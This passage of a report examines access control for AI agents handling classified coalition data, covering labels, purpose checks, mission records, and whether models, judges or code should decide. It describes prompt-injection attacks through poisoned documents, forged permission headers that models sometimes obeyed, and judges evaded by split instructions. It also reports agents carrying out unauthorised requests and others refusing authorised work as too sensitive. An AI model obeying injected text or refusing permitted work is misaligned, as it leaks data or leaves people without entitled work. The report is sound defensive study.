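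Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications that trap data in separate systems. An August notice about ACME described hundreds of officials using archaic software, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. The department appears to be moving quickly. By 24 November it was rolling out a new system for handling classified information, according to *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026), which Federal News Network filed under ACME.

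If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. An original decision is the first ruling that information is classified, and until now only specially designated officials have made one. Feinberg's phrase could describe a register of decisions that officials still make, or a system that makes them. The difference matters for accountability because American rules require a classified document to identify the official who classified it, by name and position or by a personal identifier. Anyone who bases a new document on classified sources must identify themselves on it in the same way. As long as those rules stand, a person is accountable for each label, even if that person only approved ACME's suggestion.

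The direction looked different in 2024, when ARLIS (2024), a research laboratory working on a Defense Department declassification project, told a public meeting that technology "will never supplant humans, but could augment them". The original decision to classify, which the project did not cover, is at least as sensitive as declassification.

Public evidence on how well software labels documents is thin. For *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a 2025 report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Gelbard and Hamilton trained several models to predict the original classification level of declassified government documents. The model that was best at finding top-secret documents identified just over 70% of them and put the rest at a lower level. That model, DeBERTa, is very small by current standards, and ACME may do far better. The report's caution about its data is harder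 to dismiss, because the labels treated as correct came from human classifiers, whose markings are uncertain, and a model trained on over-classified documents can learn to over-classify.

A wrong label undermines every check that follows. Suppose ACME or an officer mislabels D3 as SECRET and releasable to A and B, with no compartment. Berg then satisfies all five conditions. The checker allows the search, the log records the decision as proper, and the chunks and any brief based on D3 inherit the mistake. Correcting D3's label later does not retrieve the copies already made.

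Labelling errors also add up because an agent reads many records. If 1% of records were labelled too low and the errors were independent, an agent that read thirty records for a brief would have a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of reading at least one mislabelled record.

Labels that are too high do a different kind of damage. If someone put the road survey in ORCHID, Berg would lose the safest source for planning the convoy. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security made a similar point to Lawrence about coalitions, where over-classification keeps information from partners who need it. Wallin thought automation could reduce such errors but might also produce new ones faster. Staff are more likely to notice labels that are too high than labels that are too low, because officers complain when they cannot open a file but may never know that they have access to one they should not see.

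### Releasability and originator control

Adding a nation to a label's releasability list widens the audience, whereas adding a restriction such as a compartment narrows it. Oracle documents an encoding that handles this by giving each country an inverted bit. In a classified label the bit is on by default, meaning that the data is not releasable to that country, and it turns off only when someone explicitly adds the country. A text based on two sources must respect the exclusions of both, so it may go only to nations on both lists.

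Under originator control, whoever produced the information keeps the right to approve its further release. Nation A may let its own officers read a report from nation B, but it needs B's permission to show the report to nation C. The label therefore needs an originator field, separate from the list of nations.

American markings can supply this, but not always. A portion with foreign information may show the country and the classification level. If the country's identity is secret, the marking becomes "FGI", for foreign government information, and the agency keeps a separate record of the source. If even the foreign origin is secret, the rules require the agency to mark the document as though it were entirely American. Software that relied on the marking would then apply American release rules to another government's information. A checker that is expected to handle such material needs access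 to a protected record of the true originator.

National levels cause another problem, because condition 1 compares the user's level with the data's as if both were on one scale. NATO has four levels, the lowest of which is RESTRICTED, but American rules permit only three markings for classified information, and RESTRICTED is not one of them. A policy file, which governs how software matches labels with clearances, can include "equivalences" that map another policy's labels to local ones (Isode, 2023).

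Mapping RESTRICTED to unclassified would remove protection, so a cautious nation maps it up to CONFIDENTIAL. If the document later returns to its originator with only the new label, some of the originator's own staff may no longer be able to open it. Keeping the original label alongside the new one avoids this.

### When a nation joins or leaves

While all three nations belong to the mission, Berg may read D1 and D2 but not D3. Suppose nation B withdraws after a day. The labels on D1 and D2 still include B, and condition 5 still holds because the mission continues for A and C. Berg therefore keeps access to both records under the five conditions as they stand.

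The rule needs to take account of current membership. Condition 3 becomes

nation(user) ∈ releasability(data) ∩ members(mission)

and B's withdrawal changes the answers as follows:

| Record | Releasability on the label | Berg before | Nations allowed after B leaves | Berg after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | A, B, C | Yes | A, C | No |
| D2 | A, B | Yes | A | No |
| D3 | A | No | A | No |

Adams's access stays the same. The checker will refuse Berg's next search if it looks up the membership at each call. The checker cannot recover the copies of D1 and D2 that nation B already holds, or any brief the agent has sent to Berg. Nation B may also want its own contributions back. If its engineers wrote part of the road survey, nation A can find every chunk of their text only if the index recorded each chunk's originator.

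Labelling data with the names of the nations allowed to see it keeps each release a deliberate decision, because a nation that joins the mission gets no classified data until originators add it to the labels. Some designers might prefer the label "releasable to mission members", with software working out who the members are. That handles departures well, but a fourth nation joining the mission would gain access to everything with that label, including reports that originators agreed to share only with A, B and C. Naming nations is slower, and commanders who need to share data quickly will dislike the delay.

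Richard and colleagues describe a scenario in which a new partner nation connects its own agent system to a coalition's shared one, bringing its own classification regime, rules of engagement and chain of authority. Technically this is just another connection, but it changes who exchanges information with whom without any national authority having decided on the change. It also makes the certified inventory of connected systems out of date.

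### Summaries for a coalition orchestrator

The same illustrative scenario shows why labels on source documents are not enough. Several allied nations run their own agents. A coalition-level orchestrator, an agent that coordinates the others, combines their output to support joint decisions. The national agents return summaries in ordinary language instead of structured data.

Suppose nation A's agent reads D1, D2 and D3 and sends this summary: "Use the southern road. The northern bridge will be unsafe on the second night." Neither sentence appears in the sources, so neither has a label to copy. D1's label would be too permissive because the warning came from D3. Without a label, the orchestrator would have no reliable way to determine which restrictions apply to the summary.

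Under American rules, a person who writes a new document from classified sources carries the sources' markings forward to each portion and attaches a list of the sources. An agent's software can list the sources but can't reliably mark each sentence. The safe label is therefore the strictest combination of all three, SECRET with ORCHID and releasable only to A, which keeps the summary from an orchestrator that serves B and C. Before nation A can send it, someone must judge what the warning would reveal and approve the release. If the agent had read only D1, its summary could be CONFIDENTIAL and go to all three nations.

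The label should be sent in its own field, outside the summary's text. Richard and colleagues observe that the interface between two agents is text that one model generates at runtime and the other interprets, whereas conventional software has an interface specification that testers can examine in advance. If the label were another sentence in the summary, the orchestrator's model might misread it or leave it out. A separate field could be specified in advance, so that the policy checker could enforce the label and testers could check that it works.

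Even when every summary is labelled correctly, the orchestrator can be unable to produce a combined picture that any nation may read. Suppose three nations each share their summary with one partner: A's is releasable to A and B, B's to B and C, and C's to A and C. Each nation may read two of the summaries, but none may read all three, so none may read a picture based on all of them. The orchestrator could keep the summaries separate and show each nation only the two it may read, but whichever nation owned the computers running the orchestrator would still receive a summary that had not been released to it.

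## Declaring and checking purpose and mission

Adams has the clearance and nationality needed to read the medical roster (D4), but may not open it while planning a resupply because that task does not require it. Palantir's *Markings*, a guide to the access controls in the company's software, likewise advises administrators that a user who is eligible for access should not always have it.

The originator of the data writes its permitted purposes on the label once, where others can inspect them. The purpose of a request is much harder to determine because it depends on what someone intends to do.

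### The purpose tree

The method comes from commercial privacy. Around 2000, companies were promising customers that they would use an address, say, for shipping but not for marketing. Ordinary databases could not enforce such promises because they checked who was requesting data but not why. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) describes a system in which each piece of data carries its intended purposes, each request carries an access purpose, and the system checks whether they are compatible.

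Purposes form a tree, with general purposes above specific ones. The coalition's tree might look like this:

- mission support
  - logistics
    - resupply planning
      - route planning
    - vehicle repair
  - medical support
    - casualty evacuation
    - fitness reviews

A label can list allowed purposes and prohibited purposes. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree. Prohibiting a purpose rules out everything below it and everything above it. A request for purpose *p* complies with the label if

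*p* ∈ descendants(allowed) and *p* ∉ descendants(prohibited) ∪ ancestors(prohibited)

where every purpose counts as its own ancestor and descendant. If a purpose falls under both lists, the prohibition wins.

D4 allows medical support and prohibits nothing. The descendants of medical support include medical support itself, casualty evacuation and fitness reviews, but not resupply planning, so Adams's request fails. Declaring the broader purpose of mission support would also fail, because permission does not pass upwards from medical support. For the road survey (D1), which allows resupply planning, Adams could declare either resupply planning or the narrower purpose of route planning.

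A prohibition on one purpose also applies to any broader purpose that includes it. Suppose nation A decides that nobody may use the roster for fitness reviews, which determine whether a soldier stays in post. If an officer could still declare medical support in general, the officer would have access for a purpose that includes fitness reviews. The officer therefore has to declare a more specific purpose that excludes them.

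| Declared purpose | D4 as labelled | D4 with fitness reviews prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Resupply planning | No | No |
| Mission support | No | No |
| Medical support | Yes | No |
| Casualty evacuation | Yes | Yes |
| Fitness reviews | Yes | No |

The third row is a nuisance for administrators because one prohibition on a narrow purpose stops every agent that declares the broader one, including agents doing legitimate work. In *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, a longer treatment of the model, Byun and Li concede that prohibitions are not strictly necessary, since a longer list of allowed purposes can always replace them. They keep prohibitions because exceptions are shorter to write and because some organisations must guarantee that a particular use never happens.

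Sometimes allowing or refusing access outright is too coarse. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) adds purposes with conditions attached. Nation A could use such a purpose to let resupply planners see how many medics are on the roster but not their names.

Byun and Li also say that they are not concerned with information flow. Their test governs the reading of D4, but an agent that had read the roster for casualty evacuation could still put a name from it into the arguments of a later tool call. Checks on outgoing data have to deal with that.

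### Where the declared purpose comes from

The simplest method is to let the officer pick a purpose from a list. Byun and Li chose this method for their system, but admit that it requires complete trust in the users if used on its own. For example, Berg could declare medical support and open D4.

They therefore added a second check of whether the user may claim the purpose. Administrators grant each purpose to a conditional role, which is a role with conditions on the person and the circumstances. In their example, members of an e-mail marketing team may use customer data for service updates only if their staff record lists that job and the time is between nine and five. The coalition could grant the medical support purpose only to medical planners assigned to this mission, and only during its 48 hours. Berg is a logistics planner, so the checker would refuse Berg's claim before comparing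 anything with the label.

An officer who holds two roles could still declare a false purpose. If Adams were also the mission's deputy medical planner, Adams could declare medical support and read the roster out of curiosity about a colleague. Later actions in the session might expose the lie. For example, it would be suspicious if a medical session planned a route for supply trucks and sent the result to Berg. But if Adams just read the roster and logged off, the log would look normal.

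An honest declaration can also become out of date. Cloudflare sells a login screen that asks users why they need access. According to Cloudflare's *Require purpose justification*, users of an application with an eight-hour session give a reason once every eight hours, so a reason given in the morning still covers work done in the afternoon. An agent could make several hundred calls in that time.

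Alternatively, the mission system can assign the purpose. When the headquarters opens the resupply mission, the system attaches the purpose "resupply planning" to every request with that mission's identifier, so Adams does not choose one. Adams can no longer lie about the purpose, but whoever writes the mission record still can, or can make the purpose overly broad so that the record will not need amending later. A false or overly broad record affects everyone on the mission, but it is fairly easy to find because a reviewer can compare it with the order it came from.

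The purpose should belong to the mission, not to the agent. Byun and Li considered registering one purpose for each application but concluded that this does not work for complex applications, which use data for several purposes. A general-purpose agent can use data for more purposes than almost any other application.

Finally, a model could infer the purpose from the conversation. Byun and Li considered a simpler version, in which the system would infer the purpose from the user's role, the data, the application and the time of day, but doubted that it could do so accurately and efficiently. A language model has more information because it can read the request itself. Officers would not have to fill in a form, but they could word a request misleadingly, and the model could misunderstand an honest request or be misled by a poisoned document in the conversation. Nobody would notice these errors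 unless the officer or the mission record also supplied a purpose to compare with the model's.

### How well models infer the task

El Helou, Ryder and colleagues at Cisco (2026) have measured how often such inferences go wrong. Their paper, *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI*, tests task-based access control, in which an agent may use a tool only if the tool suits the task its user gave it. In ordinary authorisation, they note, the server that grants access has no access to the user's request, so a hijacked agent can request anything within its permissions.

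Their design puts a software layer around the agent that intercepts all its traffic. Five fixed checks confirm that nobody has altered the tool descriptions, that the model requested the call, that the tool and the arguments match that request, and that the result reaches the model unchanged. A call prompted by an injected instruction can pass all five. In their banking example, a malicious instruction tells the model to transfer money before it answers a question about the balance. The fixed checks don't catch this because the model does request the transfer.

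To catch such cases, El Helou and colleagues add two steps, each a single call to a language model.

1. The extractor reads the conversation up to the first tool call and writes a short, self-contained description of what the user wants.
2. The matcher receives that description with the name and description of the requested tool, and decides whether the tool is appropriate.

The split keeps the full conversation away from the authorisation server. This would be useful in a headquarters, where the conversation may be more sensitive than the task.

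No suitable public test data existed, so the team built three datasets. The base set pairs written tasks with tools from 12 business systems. Five language models checked the labels, and five people judged the cases where the models partly disagreed with the labels. The team kept a disputed case only if all five people agreed. This left 935 test pairs.

The researchers then turned these pairs into conversations using two methods. One method used templates to produce 3,242 test conversations, some of which contain misleading details. In one example, a user wants to remove a link between two tickets in an issue tracker but also mentions a page number from another program, which the wrong tool would need as its argument.

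The other method generated 1,870 test conversations between three models simulating the user, the assistant and the tools. In the irrelevant cases, the assistant had a hidden instruction to call a particular unsuitable tool while appearing helpful, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for a hijacked agent.

El Helou and colleagues ran both steps on each of four models. The table compares the base set with the simulated conversations in which the user and assistant exchanged several messages:

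| Model | Single request: irrelevant calls permitted | Single request: relevant calls blocked | Several messages: irrelevant calls permitted | Several messages: relevant calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 0% | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3% | 2% | 13% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 2% | 10% | 7% |

On the template conversations with several messages, the models permitted between 2% and 12% of irrelevant calls. The simulated conversations were harder, probably in part because the extractor reads the assistant's messages as well as the user's. A hijacked assistant can therefore write messages that make an irrelevant call seem relevant.

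Permitting one in ten irrelevant calls is too lax for classified data, and El Helou and colleagues conclude that such checks are not yet enough on their own for high-stakes work. Wrong refusals also matter. At Sonnet's 7% rate, an agent that made forty legitimate calls for a brief would lose about three of them if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because the matcher would be judging the same few tools against the same task. One mistake could therefore block a tool for the whole session.

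Stronger models have appeared since and may do better, but the test was easier than real use in some ways. The conversations are synthetic, and the team discarded the base cases on which people disagreed, although a staff officer's requests are often ambiguous. Each conversation tests only one tool, whereas a tool that looks irrelevant may be a necessary step towards a relevant one. And because the extractor stops at the first tool call, the tests never include a poisoned document that the agent has retrieved.

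A more basic difficulty for Adams and Berg is that the matcher checks the tool but not its arguments. `search_reports` is appropriate for resupply planning, so the matcher would allow it whether the agent was looking for the road survey or the medical roster. Only the purposes on D4's label distinguish the two searches.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes another proposal, PAuth, which does check the arguments. It authorises particular values, such as the account number and amount of a transfer, as part of the task. In the worked example, it could tie `send_brief` to Berg's mailbox. PAuth's designers also found no benchmark that tested this directly, so they built one from an existing set of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks.

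### The mission record

If the mission system is to supply the purpose, an authorised person has to write the mission down in a form that the checker can read. The resupply mission's record might contain:

- **Purpose:** resupply planning
- **Members:** Adams and Berg, as logistics planners
- **Area:** the northern and southern routes
- **Tools:** `search_reports`, `plan_route`, `send_brief`
- **Expiry:** 48 hours after approval
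- **Approval:** the name of the officer who authorised it

Several recent designs for commercial agents have similar records. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) defines an agent's authority as a set of pairs, each a tool and an operation on it. The system grants the set when the task starts and withdraws it when the task ends. The resupply agent could then use `search_reports` to read reports but not to edit them, even if Adams is allowed to edit them.

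In *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), work that an agent accepts becomes a task with a fixed identifier, an assignment and any approval it needs. A question from one agent to another gets a read-only reply and creates no task. The planning agent could therefore ask the terrain sub-agent what a survey result implies, but would need authority to commission new work from the sub-agent.

A mission record still covers two days of work and several tools, many of which a given request doesn't need. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes turning each request into a short-lived certificate that can remove tools from the authorised set but never add any. If Adams asked only for a comparison of the two roads, the certificate would leave out `send_brief`, and an instruction hidden in the road survey could not make the agent send anything. The certificate would not give this protection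 if Adams asked for a brief to Berg, because it would then have to include `send_brief`.

With a record in place, condition 5 of the access rule can require not only an active mission but also that the user is a member, the tool is on the list, the request concerns the mission's area, and the time is before the expiry. The area is harder to check than the rest. The checker can compare map coordinates with the area, but a text search for "northern bridge" has no coordinates, and the labels on D1 to D4 have no field for location. To enforce this limit, designers have to add a location to the data or restrict the search tool to an index of the area.

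Access can expire too early or too late. If the convoy leaves late, access ends at hour 48 with the trucks still on the road. If it arrives at hour 30, Adams's agent keeps access it no longer needs for another 18 hours. Somebody therefore has to close a mission when it ends, and an extension should need a fresh approval, or missions will tend to become permanent. Closing the mission record ends access quickly only if the identity service checks the record whenever it renews a credential.

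### Drift and urgent needs

Planning sessions usually stray from their original subject. Halfway through this one, Adams asks whether any of the drivers has medical training, and the agent tries to open D4. The checker blocks the request, and what happens next depends on the design.

PAuth always alerts the user when it forbids a call on its own decision. That suits a bank customer, who can decide what happens to the money in the account. Adams doesn't own D4 and can't waive nation A's restriction on it, so asking Adams to approve the call would defeat the check. The alert could instead give Adams the reason the search failed and the name of the medical planner, who is allowed to open the roster and can judge how much of it to pass on.

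Drift can also stay within what the record allows. For example, the agent might stop comparing roads and start compiling everything known about the villages beside them. The tool, area and purpose still match the record, so the checker allows every search. A narrower purpose or a limit on the number of records would catch some of this, but would also cause more refusals of legitimate work.

The purpose can also change in an emergency. If a mine hits the convoy, Adams needs to know at once which drivers are medics. The purpose is now casualty evacuation, which Adams's role does not include. A duty officer could add that purpose to the mission record for two hours, or the system could offer an emergency override that opens the roster immediately and sends the case for review. Speed matters for security as well as for the casualties. If an amendment takes an hour, staff will learn to write every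 conceivable purpose into the record at the start, and the purpose check will then exclude very little.

### Palantir's combined controls

Palantir sells a product that combines purpose checks with the other checks. A Palantir privacy white paper (2024) focuses on Foundry, the company's data platform, and says that Foundry often serves as the base for Gotham, the company's defence and intelligence product. Palantir's *AIP architecture*, which describes its layer for language models, says that every operation by a human or an agent complies with role-, marking- and purpose-based controls and that the system logs each action.

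A role grants access to a project or a file. Markings restrict that access, because a user needs every marking on a file to open it. If ORCHID were a marking, the owner of a folder could give Berg a role there and Berg still could not open D3. The owner could not remove the marking either, because that takes a separate permission, which administrators manage centrally.

Palantir's *Classification-based Access Controls* adds ranked levels and either/or groups for government data, so that a file can be open to users from nation A or nation B. These controls are off by default in Foundry, and customers need Palantir's help to configure them. Luckey attributed the NGC2 fault to existing features not being switched on, which is a reason to check whether these controls are on.

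Purposes work differently from the declarations in Byun and Li's system. According to the white paper, administrators link a purpose to particular data, down to single cells of a table. Users apply to join the purpose, somebody approves or rejects them, and their access expires on a set date. A purpose of this kind is close to a mission record. Adams would belong to the resupply purpose, which would include D1, D2 and D3 but not D4.

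Foundry can also limit a session to some of a user's markings. A user who works on several cases can choose the markings at login, so that an investigator reviewing one case does not see another. The same feature could separate two missions, if agents inherit the session's limits. Some users can instead choose "No scoped session", which gives them all their markings at once. An agent working for one of them in that mode would have access to much more data.

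All of this is the company's own account, illustrated with invented data. It gives no figures for how often the purpose controls refuse a request or how often reviewers find that a stated purpose was false.

### Whether a declared purpose is only a form

Officers under time pressure will choose whichever option gives them access, and a login screen cannot establish what they intend. Palantir's white paper unintentionally supports this objection, since it says an administrator can accept a ticked box as a justification, and such a check excludes nobody if everyone ticks the box.

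Supporters reply that giving a reason deters misuse and leaves evidence. Palantir's *Checkpoints* describes a tool that can interrupt more than 60 kinds of action, such as an export, to ask for a reason. The tool stores the answer with the user's name, the time and the data involved. Jagasia and Wee (2021), both Palantir engineers, argued in *Lightweight Purpose Justification Service for Embedded Accountability* that asking for a reason reminds users of the policy as they act, and that reviewers can judge from the stated reason and the context whether the purpose was appropriate. They listed greater awareness and better training among the outcomes but did not measure whether people answered honestly.

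Declaring a purpose is a weak defence against a dishonest officer if nothing else is checked. It becomes a real restriction when the checker accepts only purposes that the officer's role and mission allow, because an officer who lies can then get only data that they could have had for another permitted task.

The case for checking declared purpose is stronger with agents than it was with people. Suppose Adams holds both roles and honestly declares resupply planning. If the agent follows an instruction in the poisoned road survey to fetch the medical roster, the checker refuses the call, although Adams could have opened the roster in a different session. This works even if no one detects the injection. It does require that only Adams or the mission system can set the purpose, because if the agent could change it through a tool call, the attacker would include that step in the instructions.

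The record is useful only if someone reads it. Palantir's *Review checkpoint records* notes that none of the default roles includes permission to review records by resource, so an organisation has to give somebody that job. When an agent makes the calls, the reviewer may have to decide whether three hundred of them fit one stated reason. El Helou and colleagues' matcher might be more useful for this review than for deciding whether to allow a call. If it wrongly flags a call in review, the reviewer loses a few minutes, whereas a wrong refusal during planning could hold up the convoy.

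## Choosing who decides: the model, a second model or fixed rules

El Helou and colleagues' matcher let a language model rule on whether a tool suited a task. The same choice of decision-maker arises for the rest of the access rule. When Berg's agent requests the source report (D3), some component has to answer yes or no. Designers have tried three:

- The working model, which is the model that runs the agent. Its instructions or its training are meant to stop it from making calls the user may not make. This needs no extra component.
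- A judge model, which is a second language model that reads the proposed call and returns a verdict. It can interpret words, and designers can keep untrusted documents away from it.
- Rules in code, where an ordinary program compares the user's attributes with the data's label. It cannot interpret anything, but it gives the same answer every time.

### Leaving it to the working model

In some agent software, the working model decides by default whether to allow a tool call. In *SUDOBENCH*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) audited four related open-source systems that connect agents to chat channels and tools. None gave the model a stable identifier for the sender or a list of what the sender was allowed to do, and the audit found no code that compared a tool call with the user's permissions.

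They then tested how well models decide when given this information, using SudoBench, a benchmark of 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. The two scenarios in a pair have the same request, document and tool, but they differ in one fact supplied by the software, which makes the request authorised in one and unauthorised in the other. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague. A header added by the software identifies the memo's author as a verified member of staff in one scenario and as an unverified outsider in the other. A model passes a pair only if it acts in the authorised scenario and not in the unauthorised one, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

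The pairs cover three kinds of attack, with 45 pairs each, and all three could occur in the coalition:

- The user lacks permission, as when Berg asks for D3.
- An unverified author's document contains the instruction, as in the poisoned road survey.
- A verified colleague's document asks for something the session does not permit, as if a genuine memo from Adams told Berg's agent to fetch D3.

Siu and colleagues ran ten models from spring 2026 under four conditions, and calculated a fifth in which code blocks every unauthorised call:

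| What the model received | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests not completed | Pairs with both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorisation information | 60% | 39% | 6% |
| Source of each document | 46% | 37% | 20% |
| List of permissions | 17% | 39% | 46% |
| Both | 14% | 37% | 49% |
| Both, with unauthorised calls blocked by code | 0% | 37% | 63% |

The information cut unauthorised actions by three quarters, but the models still carried out an average of one in seven unauthorised requests, which is far too many for classified data. Results also varied widely between models. With both kinds of information, Grok 4.20 still carried out 68% of unauthorised requests. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of them, but completed only 33% to 61% of the authorised ones.

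Failures on authorised requests barely changed across conditions. In a sample of 500, the model refused 22% because the material was sensitive ("this is HR data"), without mentioning any authorisation. An agent that does this might decline to open D3 for Adams because it is a source report, and then recommend the northern bridge. Other runs failed because they hit the benchmark's limit of five turns. Excluding those runs raises the completion rate with both kinds of information from 63% to 67%.

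Code cannot repair these failures, because it can block a call but cannot make one the model never requested. Telling the model what the user may do is still worthwhile. It made little difference to the average completion rate, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 32% to 60%.

An attacker can also forge information in the context. Siu and colleagues put a false header or a false permission into the documents while the true information was present, and the models followed the forgery in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false permissions. These forgeries were simple, and a determined attacker would probably do better.

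### Adding a separate check

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, a separate check and fine-tuning (further training on examples) on one task. The system had to write a database query if the role it was given permitted the query, and refuse if not. The tests used Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions about databases, and gave each database four roles with different access to its tables and columns. For the separate check, one model wrote the query and another compared it with the policy.

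The table shows results for one small model, Mistral-7B. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden queries that the system refused.

| Design | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral decides and writes the query | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Mistral writes, Mistral checks | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Mistral writes, GPT-4o-mini checks | 0.87 | 0.82 |
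| Mistral fine-tuned on Spider | 0.93 | 0.66 |

Checking access separately from writing the query helped somewhat, and using a stronger checker helped much more. Fine-tuning gave the best score on Spider, but most of that advantage disappeared on BIRD, which has more complex databases and longer policies. Some small models wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query, so software that acts on a model's verdict should discard everything after a refusal.

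Every design performed worse with long policies. As the average policy grew from 2,700 to 22,700 characters, the reported rate of wrongful permits rose from 5.5% to 33% for the two-step check and from 8% to 40% for the fine-tuned model. These figures may be mislabelled, because the same results show that the two-step check refused 97% of forbidden queries under long policies, which would leave at most 3% wrongly permitted. Many of the errors may therefore have been wrongful refusals, but the error rate still rose steeply.

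All the models in this comparison are small or old, and current ones would probably score higher. For a designer, the source of the correct answers matters more. Klisura and colleagues produced them with an ordinary program that compared the tables and columns in each known query with the role's permissions. For rules like these, even a perfect model would only match that program's output.

### Training permissions into the model

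Other researchers have tried to make the working model more dependable. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) describes six models fine-tuned on examples of which requests each role in a company may make. On data adapted from an existing set of instructions, the models granted 20% to 31% of forbidden requests when they gave a yes or no, and 24% to 34% when they answered or refused directly. The models had to infer the policy from examples, which is harder than applying a stated rule.

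Stating the permissions gives much better results. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to write out a permission check before every answer or tool call. The model lists the permissions the task needs, those the user has, and then its decision. When the two sets did not match, the models refused nearly every time. Prompts meant to persuade them to comply succeeded in fewer than 0.3% of these cases. On authorised phone commands, the models chose correctly about 95% of the time.

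Those tests assume that the labels are right, because the software writes them into the prompt. The persuasive prompts came from the user, so they do not show what would happen if a retrieved document contained a forged label. The tool test used 640 single-step phone commands, whereas a planning agent might make forty calls in a row.

In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, according to the user's permission level. They tested this on questions about hospital records already in the model's context. With the permission rules in the prompt, one model disclosed restricted information in 9% of cases and another in 42%. With the adjustment, the rates fell to 0% and 2.5%. That would be useful for shared briefs, but the test covered written answers, not tool calls. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and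 recommend the method as an addition to existing access control.

Both methods also tie the protection to one model. Staff would have to repeat the training and testing after a change of vendor, such as the US Defense Department's move away from Anthropic. They could adjust activations only if they had access to the new model's internals.

### Putting a judge on the calls

Judge models have recently become fast enough to check every call. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 22 "decision models", which return probabilities instead of text, and two general models. Beno's company, Agent Approve, sells software that uses such judges. The test set contained 2,643 synthetic tool calls by coding agents, labelled against 28 rules about actions such as permanently deleting data.

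When each rule was a single sentence, Jev 1.14, a leading model, detected 89% of the violations but would have interrupted 31% of harmless actions. Adding examples of what each rule did and did not cover raised detection to 98% and cut needless interruptions to 5%, with a typical response time of 120 milliseconds. Much of a judge's accuracy therefore depends on how precisely the rule is written. Even at 5%, an agent making forty harmless calls for a brief would be interrupted about twice. Beno does not claim that the judges would withstand a determined attacker.

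Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, combined a judge with code and measured what each contributed. Their system works in three steps:

1. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission names a tool, the allowed source of each sensitive argument, and usually a limit on the number of uses.
2. Code compares every proposed call with the list, including the actual values of the arguments.
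3. If a call needs a permission that is not on the list, a judge model reviews it and may add the permission. Code then checks the call again.

In the worked example, the list could require the recipient of `send_brief` to come from Adams's own request. An address planted in the road survey would then fail step 2, although the tool itself is permitted. The next table gives results for an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B, under attack through poisoned tool results and poisoned memory:

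| Configuration | Successful attacks | User tasks completed | Judge calls per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 | 1.0× |
| Judge on every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
| ToolFence without argument checks | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 | 1.7× |
| ToolFence without added permissions | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 | 1.5× |

The full system did better in all four columns than using a judge on every call. Most of the system's security came from the argument checks, which are code. The judge mainly helped the agent complete tasks. When the judge could not add permissions, the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no defence.

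That power also creates a risk. In another test, attackers spread their instructions over several records so that the harmful step looked like a necessary part of the job. These attacks succeeded 29% of the time against one model and 38% against another, even with ToolFence running. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the reviewing model approving permissions that were too broad.

Letting a judge add a missing file search to an office task carries a modest risk. If it added ORCHID to Berg's permissions, it would in effect make a release decision, which only an authorised person may make. A headquarters that copied ToolFence would have to stop the judge from adding permissions for classified data and accept that the agent would finish fewer tasks unaided.

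### What rules miss and what code guarantees

The case for involving a model is that need-to-know is hard to write down as rules. Suppose Adams's agent searches for reports on the villages beside the southern road. The search makes sense if the road has flooded and the convoy needs a detour, but has little point otherwise. The user, labels, purpose and mission are the same in both cases, so the access rule gives the same decision. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) argues that such decisions depend on context that nobody can list in full, and that a language model can at least read the context.

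In *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a model interprets the context of each call but does not decide whether to allow it. The model answers five multiple-choice questions, such as whether the tool serves the user's goal and whether the request justifies the arguments. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision, and they deny the call if any answer is missing or invalid. Decisions were 31% more consistent than when a model decided directly, and none of the malicious calls in the tests went through. The attacks came from five standard templates, so a custom attack might succeed. The model can still answer a question wrongly, but a reviewer can see which answer caused the decision.

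Checks on level, compartment and nation require no interpretation, so fixed rules can decide them. In *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a design for document search, code decides access from the policy, the document's label and the requester's identity. The code does not use the wording of the request, so no wording can widen access. An assessor can also work out from the rules, before the system goes live, the result for any officer and record, which nobody can do for a language model.

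*LEANGUARD* (2026) proves that its checker allows only calls that satisfy the written policy. It also states that this guarantee holds only if the facts supplied to the checker are true, every call with consequences passes through it, and the policy matches what its owners intended. For example, if someone has mislabelled D3, code will give Berg the report every time.

### Dividing the work

A workable division follows from this. Code decides on level, compartments and nation, and it also compares the declared purpose and the mission record with the label. A model may then advise on whether the call makes sense for the task, but its advice can only make the outcome stricter. If the possible outcomes, from least to most strict, are allow, refer to a person and refuse, then

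outcome = the stricter of (rules in code, model's advice)

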